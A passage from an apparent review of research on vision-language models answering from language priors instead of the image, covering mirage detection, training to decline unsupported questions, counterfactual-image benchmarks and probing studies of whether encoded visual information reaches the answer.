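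As a remedy, they trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The model writes eight answers to each question, and training makes the answers with higher rewards than the rest more likely. The reward was 0.7 for a correct answer and 0.3 for the right format. The vision encoder stayed frozen, and each phrasing had a separate training run on 440 images. On 100 held-out images, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 39.3% on the rewritten questions and from 21.5% to 39.3% on those written from the image alone. The other two phrasings gained 23 and 27 points. On 200 questions from other sources, the untrained model scored 40.9% and the trained versions scored 48.6% to 58.4%.

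The researchers warn that some of the gain on their own questions may come from better formatting, and 100 images is a small test. The gains on outside questions are stronger evidence that the training helped. But the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and well formatted, so a lucky guess could receive the same reward as an answer read from the image. The model became more accurate, but it is unclear whether it now relies less on its prior.

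### Detecting unsupported answers

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs inside a model that its answer does not rest on the image, even when it has one. They had to label the training examples indirectly:

1. The model answers a question with the image and again without it.
2. If both replies give the same answer in similar words, the reply with the image counts as a mirage.
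3. If the reply without the image says that it can't answer, the reply with the image counts as a genuine use of vision.
4. They discard the remaining cases as ambiguous.

To keep the probes from relying on topic or wording, the researchers paraphrased each question four times and kept pairs in which one version produced a mirage and another did not. Probes on the activations passed between layers identified mirages with 65 to 75% accuracy in Ovis2.5-2B and 57 to 72% in Qwen3-VL-32B, depending on the benchmark, against 50% for guessing. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the replies did worse in every case, though by only about one percentage point for Ovis on MedXpertQA.

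Probes on the difference between a model's activations with and without the image scored much higher, up to 97%. These figures are less impressive than they look because the label depends on whether the two replies are alike. Similar replies tend to produce similar activations, so the probe can predict the label from the size of the difference. The labels also share a weakness with any blind score, because a model that reads the answer from the image still counts as producing a mirage if it would have guessed the same answer without it.

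Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text, and in the other it forms an internal representation of a picture that does not exist. Their evidence is that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose questions give little away. They measured how much the questions give away by comparing the probability that Ovis answers correctly when given the real question and when given only the prompt "What is the answer?". The real question multiplied that probability by about 3.3 on average on MMMU-Pro, but reduced it by about a third on VQA-RAD. They present the two kinds as a hypothesis because they did not intervene on the activations to see whether the answers change.

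A detector can also be outside the model. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses a network trained to match images with text to judge whether the question fits the image before releasing the answer. In its tests, 14 models answered without relevant visual evidence 57.3 to 75.0% of the time. The detector reduced this to 7.5%, or to as little as 5.9% when combined with other signals.

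### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that ordinary training barely discourages mirages. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The lowest training loss a model can reach is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains given the question and the image. For a model that ignores the image, the lowest loss is H(A | Q). The penalty for ignoring the image is the difference:

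H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

A model that ignores the image loses the information that the image adds to the question. If a cup is on the table in 90% of the training images and under it in the rest, and the image always shows which, this loss is only 0.47 bits per question. It would be a full bit if both positions were equally common. Ordinary training data also rarely pairs a question with a missing or mismatched image, so the model gets little training in how to respond in that case.

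Their method, TIDE, therefore trains on each question with four images: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong one of a different kind. The model learns to answer when given the right image and decline when given any of the others. An earlier stage trains the connector to tell right images from wrong ones, but this stage alone did not reduce mirages.

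Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on subsets of these examples to see which mattered. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of questions that the model answered as if the image supported them:

| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, different kind | Valid images refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
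| Right images only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Right and blank images | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Right images, plus refusals of unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |
| All four kinds | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |

More training on ordinary examples made mirages nearly universal. Training with blank images taught the model to notice only blank images. It learned to decline questions paired with wrong images only after training on such pairs, and it still answered 17.0% of the questions where the wrong image was of the same kind as the correct one. These mismatches are the hardest to catch because the model has to check whether the image itself shows what the question mentions.

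Ahmed and colleagues applied the full method to ten open models, training some of them several times with only the random starting point changed. On 1,000 held-out questions, the share of blank and wrong images that produced a mirage fell in all 15 runs, from a range of 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. The results from both judges, one of which was also given captions of the images, showed a decrease. Both judges reported more mirages than human annotators did, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training.

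The training also makes the models refuse questions they could have answered. Over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusals of valid images rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%, with individual runs ranging from 3.5% to 25.0%. In one run of InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 2.9%, but the model refused 44.3% of the valid images, and its accuracy on them fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. In another run, the same model refused 6.2%, with mirages at 13.5%. The trade-off can be adjusted after training by making the first word of a refusal more or less likely.

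Alternatives to training also lead to refusals of valid images. Instructing the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain when the image did not support the question reduced mirages to 7.0%, but the model then refused 38.0% of valid images. An outside detector had the same mirage rate as one trained version, 6.0%, and refused slightly fewer valid images (25.8% against 29.2%). The trained version still answered more of the valid questions correctly, 45.4% against 38.4%, because a detector can only withhold answers. The original model, which almost never refused, answered 55.2% of the valid questions correctly.

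Learning to decline did not help with images that are relevant but misleading. On HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions and altered pictures, the trained model scored 56.7% and the original 56.2%.

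## Images that contradict expectation

When the usual answer is also correct, a right answer doesn't show whether the model used the image. In a counterfactual image, such as a picture of a dog with five legs, the usual answer is wrong. If the model answers "five", the answer must come from the image. "Four" is the usual answer for dogs, and "seven" is a miscount.

An expected answer doesn't prove that the expectation overrode the image, though. As in the cup example, a model that gets only a vague impression of the legs would also say "four", and careless counting of five legs will sometimes miss one.

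### Extra legs and extra stripes

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, made small changes to familiar things. They gave mammals a fifth leg and birds a third, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, and added or removed single stars, chess pieces and board rows. Their benchmark, VLMBias, has 464 pictures at three sizes each, for a total of 1,392 images. The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

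Five models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the benchmark images they averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were the expected ones. That is about 91% of their errors. The averages by task, in percent, were:

| What the models had to judge | Correct | Expected answer | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
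| Animal legs | 2.1 | 94.1 | 3.7 |
| Logos | 6.1 | 93.0 | 0.9 |
| Flags | 9.3 | 88.9 | 1.8 |
| Chess pieces | 26.3 | 67.9 | 5.8 |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3 | 93.5 | 4.3 |
| Optical illusions | 50.9 | 49.1 | 0.1 |
| Cells in a patterned grid | 22.4 | 43.5 | 34.1 |

The illusions provide little evidence about the source of errors, because their questions are yes-or-no and half of the illusions are unaltered. Excluding the illusions lowers accuracy to 11.4% and raises the share of expected answers to 80.1%.

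The perfect scores on the unaltered images show that the models know the subjects, but not that they can count. A model could answer "four" for a puma by recognising the animal, without counting its legs. Two further experiments suggest that weak counting contributes to the errors. In the first, Vo and colleagues removed the background from the images. Accuracy rose to 38.14% and expected answers fell to 35.12%, but other errors rose from about 7% to 27%. Only about half of the shift away from expected answers was therefore towards correct ones.

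In the second experiment, the models received two labelled examples and a hint that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs. The hint reduced the share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual number from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%, but it could have reached this score by guessing "five", because one of the example animals and three quarters of the test animals had five legs. People can count the legs almost perfectly after two seconds, so unreadable images don't explain the models' errors.

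Printing the subject's name above the unchanged picture lowered average accuracy by another 4.49 points, to 12.56%. The drop was 6.56 points for o4-mini and 2.67 for GPT-4.1. Vo and colleagues take this to confirm that the bias comes from text. But the models had already recognised the subjects, and a name could also trigger what they learned from captioned photographs.

Larger models were not more accurate. Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected but incorrect answer 52.56% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 67.94% of the time with 72 billion. Models trained to point at objects did better than the large general ones. Moondream, with 2 billion parameters, counted 74.36% of the legs correctly.

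*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that training on simple computer-drawn birds and quadrupeds raised the scores of two small Qwen2.5-VL models on the altered animals from 0% to between 22 and 35%. The gains on logos, flags and the other subjects were smaller and less consistent, so the models probably learned something about legs rather than a general habit of checking the image.

Newer models have improved a lot, but unevenly. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 30.72% overall, with 84.72% on chess pieces and 4.76% on animal legs. *SABRE* (2026), which compares several such benchmarks, reports 60.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model. That figure may include the benchmark's yes-or-no questions, but these can't account for the rise, since the five older models answered only 25.11% of them correctly on altered images.

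How often a model gives the expected answer instead of the correct one also depends on the subject. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested GPT-5 on edited images in five areas. On counting, 15.1% of its answers were correct and 84.5% were the expected answer, although it scored 93.2% on the unedited images. On edited industrial images, it was right 85.1% of the time. On edited medical images, it gave the expected answer 66.3% of the time, but it scored only 60.8% on the unedited versions, so many of those errors may come from difficulty with medical images in general.

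### One question, three pictures

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViLP, a benchmark of 300 questions, each paired with three generated pictures. Each picture has a different correct answer, one expected and two unexpected. A typical question states that a soccer ball is typically a sphere, then asks for the shape of the ball in the picture. The pictures show a sphere, a cube and a torus.

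They wrote down what makes an image override a prior. For a question Q and an image I with an unexpected answer:

- P(expected | Q) ≥ δ₁
- P(unexpected | Q, I) ≥ δ₂ and D(P(· | Q), P(· | Q, I)) ≥ δ₃
- P(unexpected | Q) ≤ δ₄ and P(expected | Q, I) ≤ δ₄

The first line requires the question alone to strongly favour the expected answer. The second requires the image to make the unexpected answer likely and to shift the whole distribution of answers, where D measures the distance between two distributions. The third requires the unexpected answer to be a bad guess without the image and the expected answer to be clearly wrong with it.

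Given only the questions, GPT-4o answered 92.33% of the expected cases correctly and none of the unexpected ones, so a model can't answer the unexpected cases correctly by guessing. With the images, GPT-4o scored 66.17% on the unexpected cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the test, scored 70.00%, and people scored 98.33%.

Progress on ViLP since then looks slower than on VLMBias. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 70.3% on ViLP in *SABRE*, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. One newer model is weak evidence of a plateau, and ViLP scores depend partly on whether a model follows the answer format, not only on its prior. LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 1.67%, mainly because it wrote long replies where the benchmark requires a single word.

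The opening fact does strengthen the prior, because GPT-4o gave fewer expected answers without it when it had no image (71.33%). Surprisingly, when GPT-4o had the images, removing the fact lowered its score on the unexpected cases from 66.17% to 56.00%. Luo and colleagues suggest that the fact makes clear what the question is about. Some of GPT-4o's errors on the questions without the fact were therefore probably misunderstandings of the question. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, a weaker model, the fact made the unexpected cases harder, as intended, and removing it raised the score from 35.33% to 41.50%.

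GPT-4o did worse on the expected cases with a blurred picture than with no picture. This is another result that a simple account of priors would not predict, because a model that combined the image with its prior sensibly would fall back on the expected answer as the picture lost detail.

### Text that contradicts the picture

In VLMBias and ViLP, the expectation comes from what the model already knows. A written passage can also contradict an image directly. Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025), in *Mixed Signals*, took photographs with true statements about where things are, had GPT-4o mini expand each statement into a paragraph, and replaced the spatial relation in the paragraph with its opposite. The model then had to judge whether the original statement was true, using both the paragraph and the photograph. They define a model's bias as

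B = (% of answers that follow the image) − (% of answers that follow the text)

They count only the examples that the model answered correctly when text and image agreed. These are the results for the spatial statements, next to each model's accuracy when it had only the image:

| Model (all from 2024) | Bias B | Accuracy from the image alone, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | −74.4 | 30.6 |
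| Qwen2-VL-7B | −71.9 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | −71.9 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | −54.9 | 35.9 |
| GPT-4o | +6.9 | 67.7 |

Four of the five models mostly followed the text. Those four scored 36% or less from the image alone, although a model that always answered "true" would have scored 100%, because the original statements were all true. They could hardly use the photographs on their own, so trusting a clear paragraph was reasonable. GPT-4o, the only model that could mostly read the photographs, was also the only one that leaned towards them.

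GPT-4o's results on two other tasks are easier to interpret because it did almost equally well from either source. It told convex from concave functions 94.1% of the time from the formula and 92.5% from the plot, and when the two conflicted it strongly favoured the formula (−65.2). It told whether two points in a network were connected 92.9% of the time from a written table and 96.0% from a drawing, and when those conflicted it favoured the drawing (+52.3). So the model did not have a general preference for text, and accuracy alone does not explain which source it followed.

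GPT-4o's choice also varied with the spatial relation. It tended to follow the text for "facing", "facing away from" and "parallel to", and the image for "above", "beside" and "on top of". This fits the room experiment, where GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had far more trouble with the direction objects faced than with their positions.

Text in the prompt and knowledge from training are different sources of a model's answers, although both are often called language bias. *VTK-Bench* (2026) extends ViLP with new images and questions to distinguish answers that come from the image, the accompanying text and the model's prior knowledge.

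### Measuring the strength of the prior

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, gave five small open models captions with a missing word, together with the picture. In their example, the caption reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and the picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. They measure the strength of the linguistic prior as

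p_ling = P(ŵ | text) / (P(ŵ | text) + P(w_gold | text))

where ŵ is the word the model fills in without the picture and w_gold is the correct word. If the model gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.60 from the caption alone and "soccer" 0.02, the score is 0.97. A second measure, cross-modal coverage, is the share of the relevant visual details that the caption already mentions:

p_cov = N_L / N_V

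Human annotators count the details in the picture that are relevant to the missing word (N_V) and how many of those the caption mentions (N_L). Coverage is N_L/N_V, so a caption that mentions four of five details has a coverage of 0.8.

Across 2,839 captions, a stronger prior was associated with more wrong completions in all five models, and higher coverage with more correct ones in four. Part of the first result follows from the formula. When the model guesses correctly from the text alone, the two probabilities are equal and the score is 0.5, so captions that reveal the word get low scores.

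To find out where the models went wrong, Fang and colleagues asked them yes-or-no questions about each picture. Some tested whether the model saw the right things (are the women playing soccer?) and others whether it rejected the wrong pairing (are the women playing volleyball?). They compared cases where a model kept its wrong guess after seeing the picture with cases where it corrected the guess. The two groups differed most in rejecting the wrong pairing, which Gemma 3 4B did in 16.1% of the cases where it kept its guess and 59.8% of the cases where it corrected it. The correct answer was always "no" for these questions and always "yes" for the others, so a habit of saying "yes" could produce some of this pattern.

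When a model answered all the questions about a picture correctly, it usually completed the caption correctly too, even against a very strong prior. Accuracy was between 89.9% and 95.6%, depending on the model, when the prior's score was 0.99 or more, and 1.8 to 7.8 points higher when the score was lower. The prior-override account predicts this drop, but it is small, and for one model the lower-score group had only 43 captions. Most caption errors in this test occurred when the model also failed to answer questions about the picture correctly.

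Fang and colleagues also reworded captions to weaken the prior without changing their meaning. One caption describes a girl smelling a mushroom that a woman is "holding up to her __". Qwen2.5-VL-7B filled in "nose". With the wording "holding in front of her __", the prior score for "nose" fell from 0.998 to 0.148 and the model answered "face". They selected pairs in which rewording had this effect and present them as proof that it can happen, not as a measure of how often it does.

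In one study, larger models more often used the picture to correct a misleading caption, whereas on VLMBias larger models did worse. The tasks may explain the difference, since a general impression of the scene is enough to recognise that women are playing soccer, but noticing an animal's fifth leg requires looking closely at a detail that nothing prompts the model to check.

### Defaults that need not come from language

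Models also fall back on defaults that text can't easily explain, as with the patterned grids in VLMBias. The number of shapes in each cell rises from one at the edge to a maximum in the middle, except in one cell. In 43.45% of cases, the models gave the number that the surrounding cells implied. Because Vo and colleagues invented the grids for the test, the models can't have memorised them, and the expectation came from the rest of the picture.

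Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, tested 103 models on what another viewer sees. A card shows a string such as "81", and a toy monkey sits on the other side of it. The model has to choose what the monkey sees from four options: the string turned by 180 degrees ("18"), the string as the camera shows it ("81"), a lookalike and an unrelated string. The models repeated the camera's view in 75.88% of all answers and were right in 8.96%, well below the 25% that guessing would give. (The paper's abstract calls the first figure a share of errors, but the shares of all answers add up to 100% only if it includes the correct ones. As a share of errors it would be about 83%.)

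The researchers tested the parts of the task separately on 24 of the models. The models recognised 90.4% of the time that the monkey's view differs from the camera's. On rotation alone, they picked the correct string only 26.1% of the time, and they scored 10.3% on the full task. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that the models have both abilities but can't combine them. A simpler explanation for most of the models is that they can't rotate a string, since 26.1% is about chance. The conclusion fits a few stronger models better, such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scored 50.5% on rotation and 33.9% on the full task.

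The accuracy figure is also flawed because the benchmark's answers don't match the scene the paper describes, in which the card stands upright and the monkey faces its back. The monkey would see a blank back or, if the card were transparent, mirrored writing, so a "d" would look like a "b". The benchmark instead counts "p" as correct, which is a "d" rotated by 180 degrees. The share of repeated strings is still informative because it shows what models choose when they have no better answer.

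When the model repeats the camera's view, it reads the image correctly but reports it from the wrong side. The string "81" comes from the picture, and the answer changes when the string on the card changes, so this is not projection in the sense used so far. The image generators made a similar error when they drew "left" on the left of the picture whichever way the person faced, but in that case the word itself may have triggered the default.

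Chaudhary, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models*, placed two pictures side by side and asked models to describe the combined image. They tested 50 pairs in both left-right orders, so that the pictures' content could not determine which was described first. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described the left picture first 97% of the time. So did AIN, a model fine-tuned on Arabic, which is read from right to left.

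The researchers infer that reading direction is not the main cause and suspect the model's architecture, such as how it encodes the position of image patches. The evidence for this is weak. AIN's developers adapted an existing model, so it may have kept tendencies from earlier training, and the prompt was in English. The researchers found no instruction to start on the left in the guidelines for two large sets of image descriptions, but they did not check whether the writers did so anyway.

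The preference was also less regular with pairs of desktop screenshots. GPT-5 Nano's descriptions averaged 180 characters longer when it was told to go from right to left than from left to right. But description length and which picture comes first are different measures, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### How to tell whether a default is linguistic

The simplest way to check whether a default is linguistic is to ask the question without the picture. ViLP's expected answers pass this check, since GPT-4o gave 92.33% of them from the text alone. The leg counts can't pass it, because the question doesn't name the animal. The model has to recognise a puma in the picture before it can expect four legs from what it knows about pumas. The patterned grids also fail, because the question gives no clue to the number in the cell.

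A model's expectation that a puma has four legs could come from captioned images as easily as from text, since photographs of pumas show four legs too. To separate the two sources, researchers would need cases where what is common in text differs from what is common in images. For example, people rarely mention that a banana is yellow, so "green banana" may be more frequent in text than green bananas are in photographs. If a model's default followed the frequencies in text, that would be good evidence that it came from language.

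Another check is to change the words and leave the image unchanged. The reworded captions do this, as do the prompts that describe one layout from the viewer's perspective and from an object's. In both cases the model's answer can change. The name printed above a VLMBias picture is a weaker check, because it also changes the image and only confirms what the model had already recognised.

Changing the language model while keeping the vision encoder would be a more direct test. A default that changes with the language model is probably linguistic, while one that stays more likely comes from the encoder or the order of the visual tokens. For the left-first preference, Chaudhary and colleagues say that a model trained from the start on right-to-left text would give more conclusive evidence. Asking AIN the same question in Arabic would be a much easier first step.

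## What the models encode and what decides their answers

A model can give the same wrong answer about a cup's position whether it never received the position or received it and did not use it. Researchers distinguish these cases by reading the vectors inside a model, or by changing them and seeing what happens to the answer. They can do this only with open models, and most of those they have examined date from 2024 and 2025 and have 72 billion parameters or fewer. The leading closed models may work differently.

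### Reading vectors and changing them

Researchers train a probe in three steps:

1. They run the model on many labelled images, with its weights frozen, and save the vectors at a particular layer.
2. They train a small classifier, usually logistic regression, to predict the label from the vectors. The label might be whether a cup is left or right of a plate.
3. They test the classifier on images that it has not seen.

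A high score means that the vectors contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can read, but the model may not use it. A low score doesn't show that the information is absent, because it may be at another layer or in a form that only a more complex classifier could read.

A probe can also succeed by picking up the wording of the question. In *How Do VLMs Fail?*, Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026) made pairs of questions about the same photograph, differing in one word, and trained a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-3B to tell the original question from the altered one. When the questions asked for an attribute, such as the colour of a cart, the probe was right 94% of the time even on pairs where the changed word did not affect the model's answer, probably because it was recognising the words. Gupta and colleagues therefore trust their results only for kinds of question where the probe does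 clearly better on pairs that did change the answer. That check is weak, because a model that ignored the photograph could also change its answer when the question changes.

Two better controls are to train a second classifier on the words alone, as Ben-Levi and colleagues did for mirages, and to remove or replace the image. Liao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose between "above" and "below" as accurately with a grey picture as with the real one, so a probe trained on questions like these could score well from the names of the objects alone. A probe's score is evidence of grounding only if it falls when the image is taken away.

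The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's final output step to a vector from a middle layer to show which words the vector is closest to.

Activation patching tests whether a model's internal vectors affect its answer. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy vectors from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. Some researchers shift the vectors in a chosen direction instead of replacing them. If the answer changes, the edited vectors can influence it, but they may not normally decide it, especially if the edit is larger than any difference between real images. Replacing all the image vectors comes close to swapping the image, so the answer should change whether or not the model has a strong prior.

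### Whether the information is there

In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues estimated how many of a model's wrong answers come from missing information and how many from information that the model had but did not use. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. For each wrong answer, they checked whether a probe could detect evidence for the right answer in the model's vectors.

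The probe builds on the logit lens. For a question about the colour of a red car, the lens ranks every word in the vocabulary at each layer for each visual token that covers the car. The token's score is the share of other colours that rank below "red", so a token where "red" ranks above six of seven other colours scores 0.86. The probe combines the tokens' scores at each layer, then combines the layers with logistic regression. A second probe checks whether the model has located the car. An error counts as a failure to use information only if the probes find evidence of both the colour and the location. The colour scores can't come from the words of the question, because the visual tokens come before the question and each token draws only on the tokens before it.

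When Veikherman and colleagues compared a case where the evidence was present with one where it was absent, the combined probe scored the first higher 95% of the time for LLaVA and 91% for Qwen. By this measure, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's were failures to use information that the model had encoded. Because the probe makes mistakes, they also derived a lower bound:

μ ≥ 1 − m / m_noise

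Here μ is the true share of errors in which the model had the information, m is the share in which the probe found no evidence, and m_noise is the same share after the researchers added noise to the object. The probe sometimes gives false positives, which make m too small, and dividing by m_noise corrects for this. This assumes that the probe finds no evidence at least as often when the evidence is absent as when noise has weakened it. For LLaVA, m is 15.6% and the lower bound on μ is 77.5%, which implies that m_noise was about 69%. For Qwen, the lower bound is 61.0%.

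The assumption may not hold when a model recognises a fire engine, because "red" could then rank high on the fire engine's patches whether or not the encoder captured the colour. Noise hides the fire engine along with its colour, so the noisy images would not reveal the problem, and the probe would count the model's expectation as visual evidence.

Veikherman and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the bound. They made the models attend more to the part of the image that contained the object, which corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it had not. The unused-information account predicts a difference in this direction, but about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained. Overall, the results support that account for both models, with encoding loss as the remaining explanation for 15.6% of LLaVA's errors and 30.0% of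 Qwen's.

They cover only colour, material and shape, and spatial relations may be different. A patch on a traffic light can encode "red", but "left of" depends on where two objects are, so a patch on one of them is not enough.

Other studies have looked at position directly. In *SpatialProbe*, probes recovered which of two cubes was above the other far more often than the models answered correctly. *Readout Blindness* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied image encoders such as CLIP, which many VLMs use to process pictures. CLIP represents a caption and a photograph as one vector each and compares the vectors to judge how well they match. When it had to choose between two captions with opposite directions, such as "left of" and "right of", it chose correctly 49.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

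Li and colleagues prove that some scoring rules can't do better. A rule that treats a caption as an unordered set of words gives the same score to "a cup left of a plate" and "a plate left of a cup", however good the encoder is. CLIP's own rule isn't covered by the proof, because its text encoder does respond to word order. To find out whether CLIP's image vectors preserve direction, they left the encoder unchanged and replaced the scoring:

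1. Compare the vector for each object's name with the vector for each image patch.
2. Average the positions of the patches that match, which gives a centre for each object, c_s for the first and c_o for the second.
3. Compute D = e · (c_s − c_o), where e points in the direction that the caption names.

Suppose the cup's centre is at 0.3 of the picture's width and the plate's is at 0.7. For "the cup is left of the plate", e points left, so D is 0.4. For "right of" it is −0.4, and the method chooses "left of". These are the results in percent, next to those of two full VLMs that answered in words:

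| Test | CLIP's own score | New scoring, CLIP | New scoring, SigLIP 2 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VG-Relation, left or right | 49.6 | 90.5 | 92.1 | 65.7 | 89.7 |
| COCO-spatial | 45.3 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 65.6 | 96.2 |
| What'sUp-A (four options) | 27.0 | 31.6 | 74.3 | 44.0 | 99.4 |
| What'sUp-B | 53.7 | 93.2 | 100.0 | 65.1 | 100.0 |
| VSR, horizontal relations | 53.9 | 73.9 | 76.1 | 63.7 | 88.0 |

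Li and colleagues also paired each caption with an unrelated photograph from the same test. Scores on these five tests then fell to about the level of guessing, except for Qwen3.6-27B's 33.0% on What'sUp-A. Another test uses pairs of captions that swap who does what to whom. When the researchers compared the probabilities LLaVA-1.5 gave the two captions, it scored 93.3% with the right photograph and 88.5% with an unrelated one, so most of that accuracy came from its prior.

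The new scoring shows that the patch vectors preserve which object is where in the grid. It does not show that a language model can read positions from those vectors, because the formula supplies each patch's position, which a VLM has to infer. LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, scored 65.7% on left and right, while the new scoring reached 90.5% from CLIP features. This gap supports the unused-information account for LLaVA-1.5. Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, did about as well as the new scoring or better, so these tests show no sign of the problem in that model.

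What'sUp-A is harder to interpret. The new scoring was only 7 points above guessing with CLIP but 49 points above with SigLIP 2, and it failed to locate the objects more often with CLIP. This suggests encoding loss in CLIP, but the scoring probably also misses some of what CLIP retains, because LLaVA-1.5 scored 12 points higher than the new scoring did with CLIP.

The models more plausibly lose the direction an object faces during encoding, since the probes in *SpatialProbe* could hardly recover the axis of a rotation from two pictures.

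Models can also lose spatial information from the caption. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, changed one spatial word in a caption, for example from "on" to "beneath", and checked whether the text encoder's vector for the whole caption reflected the change. They trained a probe to identify the relation from original captions only, then tested it on the edited ones. Their measure is

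EICS = (share of edited captions for which the probe gives the new relation) − 1/(number of relations)

A score of 0 means guessing, and with 16 relations the maximum is 0.938. At CLIP's last layer, the score for spatial relations was 0.070, while a probe given only the caption's word counts scored 0.372. For colours, the scores were 0.312 and 0.332. The relation was still easy to identify from the vectors at the spatial word itself (0.930), so CLIP lost it when it condensed the caption into one vector. Part of the loss came from caption length, as most captions had five sentences. With only the edited sentence, CLIP's score rose to 0.487 and the word-count probe's rose to the maximum of 0.938.

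Garg and Shani changed only captions, so these results don't conflict with those of Veikherman and colleagues. They apply to models that compare one caption vector with one image vector, and they help explain why such models did badly on *Winoground*. When Garg and Shani swapped the two objects in a sentence and kept every word, a probe on CLIP's vector could tell the two versions apart only 57.4% of the time. A VLM that writes its answers has an advantage because every word of the question stays in its input, where later tokens can attend to it. In LLaVA-1.5, the score was at least 0.86 at the edited word but only 0.115 at the last token of the prompt.

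### Whether it reaches the answer

*Knowing Isn't Always Saying* tests whether position information influences the answer when a model has to say which quarter of an image an object is in. For each quarter, the researchers averaged the vectors at the object's name in the question. They then shifted the vector for a new image towards another quarter:

h ← h + α (C_target − C_source)

Here h is the vector at the object's name, C_target is the average for the new quarter, C_source is the average for the true one, and α is 5. They counted how often the answer changed to the new quarter and subtracted how often it did so after a random shift of the same size.

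When the prompt asked only for the letter of the answer, the shift had almost no effect in early layers and a clear one in middle and later layers. The effect at the best layer was 32.5 points for Janus-Pro-7B, 15.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 8.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The position encoded at the object's name therefore influences the answer. But most answers didn't follow the shift, even though it was five times the average difference between two quarters, so other information must matter too.

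The models differed more when the prompt asked them to think step by step. The second column gives the largest effect, in points, of the shift at the object's name. The third shows whether the same shift worked at the prompt's last token, deeper in the model.

| Models | Effect at the object's name | Effect at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.0 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.3 | Only with some prompts |
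| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, InternVL2.5-8B, InternVL3 (8B and 14B) | 0 to 4.2 | Yes |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B) | About 0 | Weak or none |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0 | None |

The researchers describe step-by-step prompts as closing the route from the object's name to the answer. Part of this is due to timing, because they measured the shift's effect on the next token, and a model about to write out its reasoning isn't choosing a letter yet. When they applied the shift just before the letter in three of the models, it again raised the score of the target answer. The shift also lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points when three models wrote out their reasoning in full, although it had almost no effect on the next token.

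Timing doesn't explain everything. A prompt that asked the models to describe where they saw the object also led to several sentences of text, yet the shift affected the next token in all ten models. Janus-Pro-7B had the largest effect, at 40.3 points. The paper calls this a 5.8-fold increase, but it compares the effects at one layer, where the effect under the letter-only prompt was weak. Compared with the best layer for the letter-only prompt (32.5 points), the increase is about a quarter. Shifting the vectors lowered the accuracy of written answers by 8 to 21 points in the other nine models but left Janus-Pro-7B's accuracy unchanged. For those nine, the results support a conditional version of the unused-information account, in which the wording of the prompt affects how well the position information reaches the answer. This effect of wording also gives the format account some support.

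Models also use information less well when they have no word for what they see. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, marked a point, shape or face in one picture and asked which of four options in a second picture matched it. They also compared the model's vectors for the marked region with those for the four options and took the most similar one. This comparison has no classifier to train and uses none of the question's words, so it avoids the main weakness of probes, although the scores below come from whichever layer did best. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B in percent, where guessing gives 25%:

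| What the model had to match | Answer given directly | Answer after reasoning | Most similar vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of objects with a name, such as a pedal | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Parts without a name | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Invented squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Famous faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

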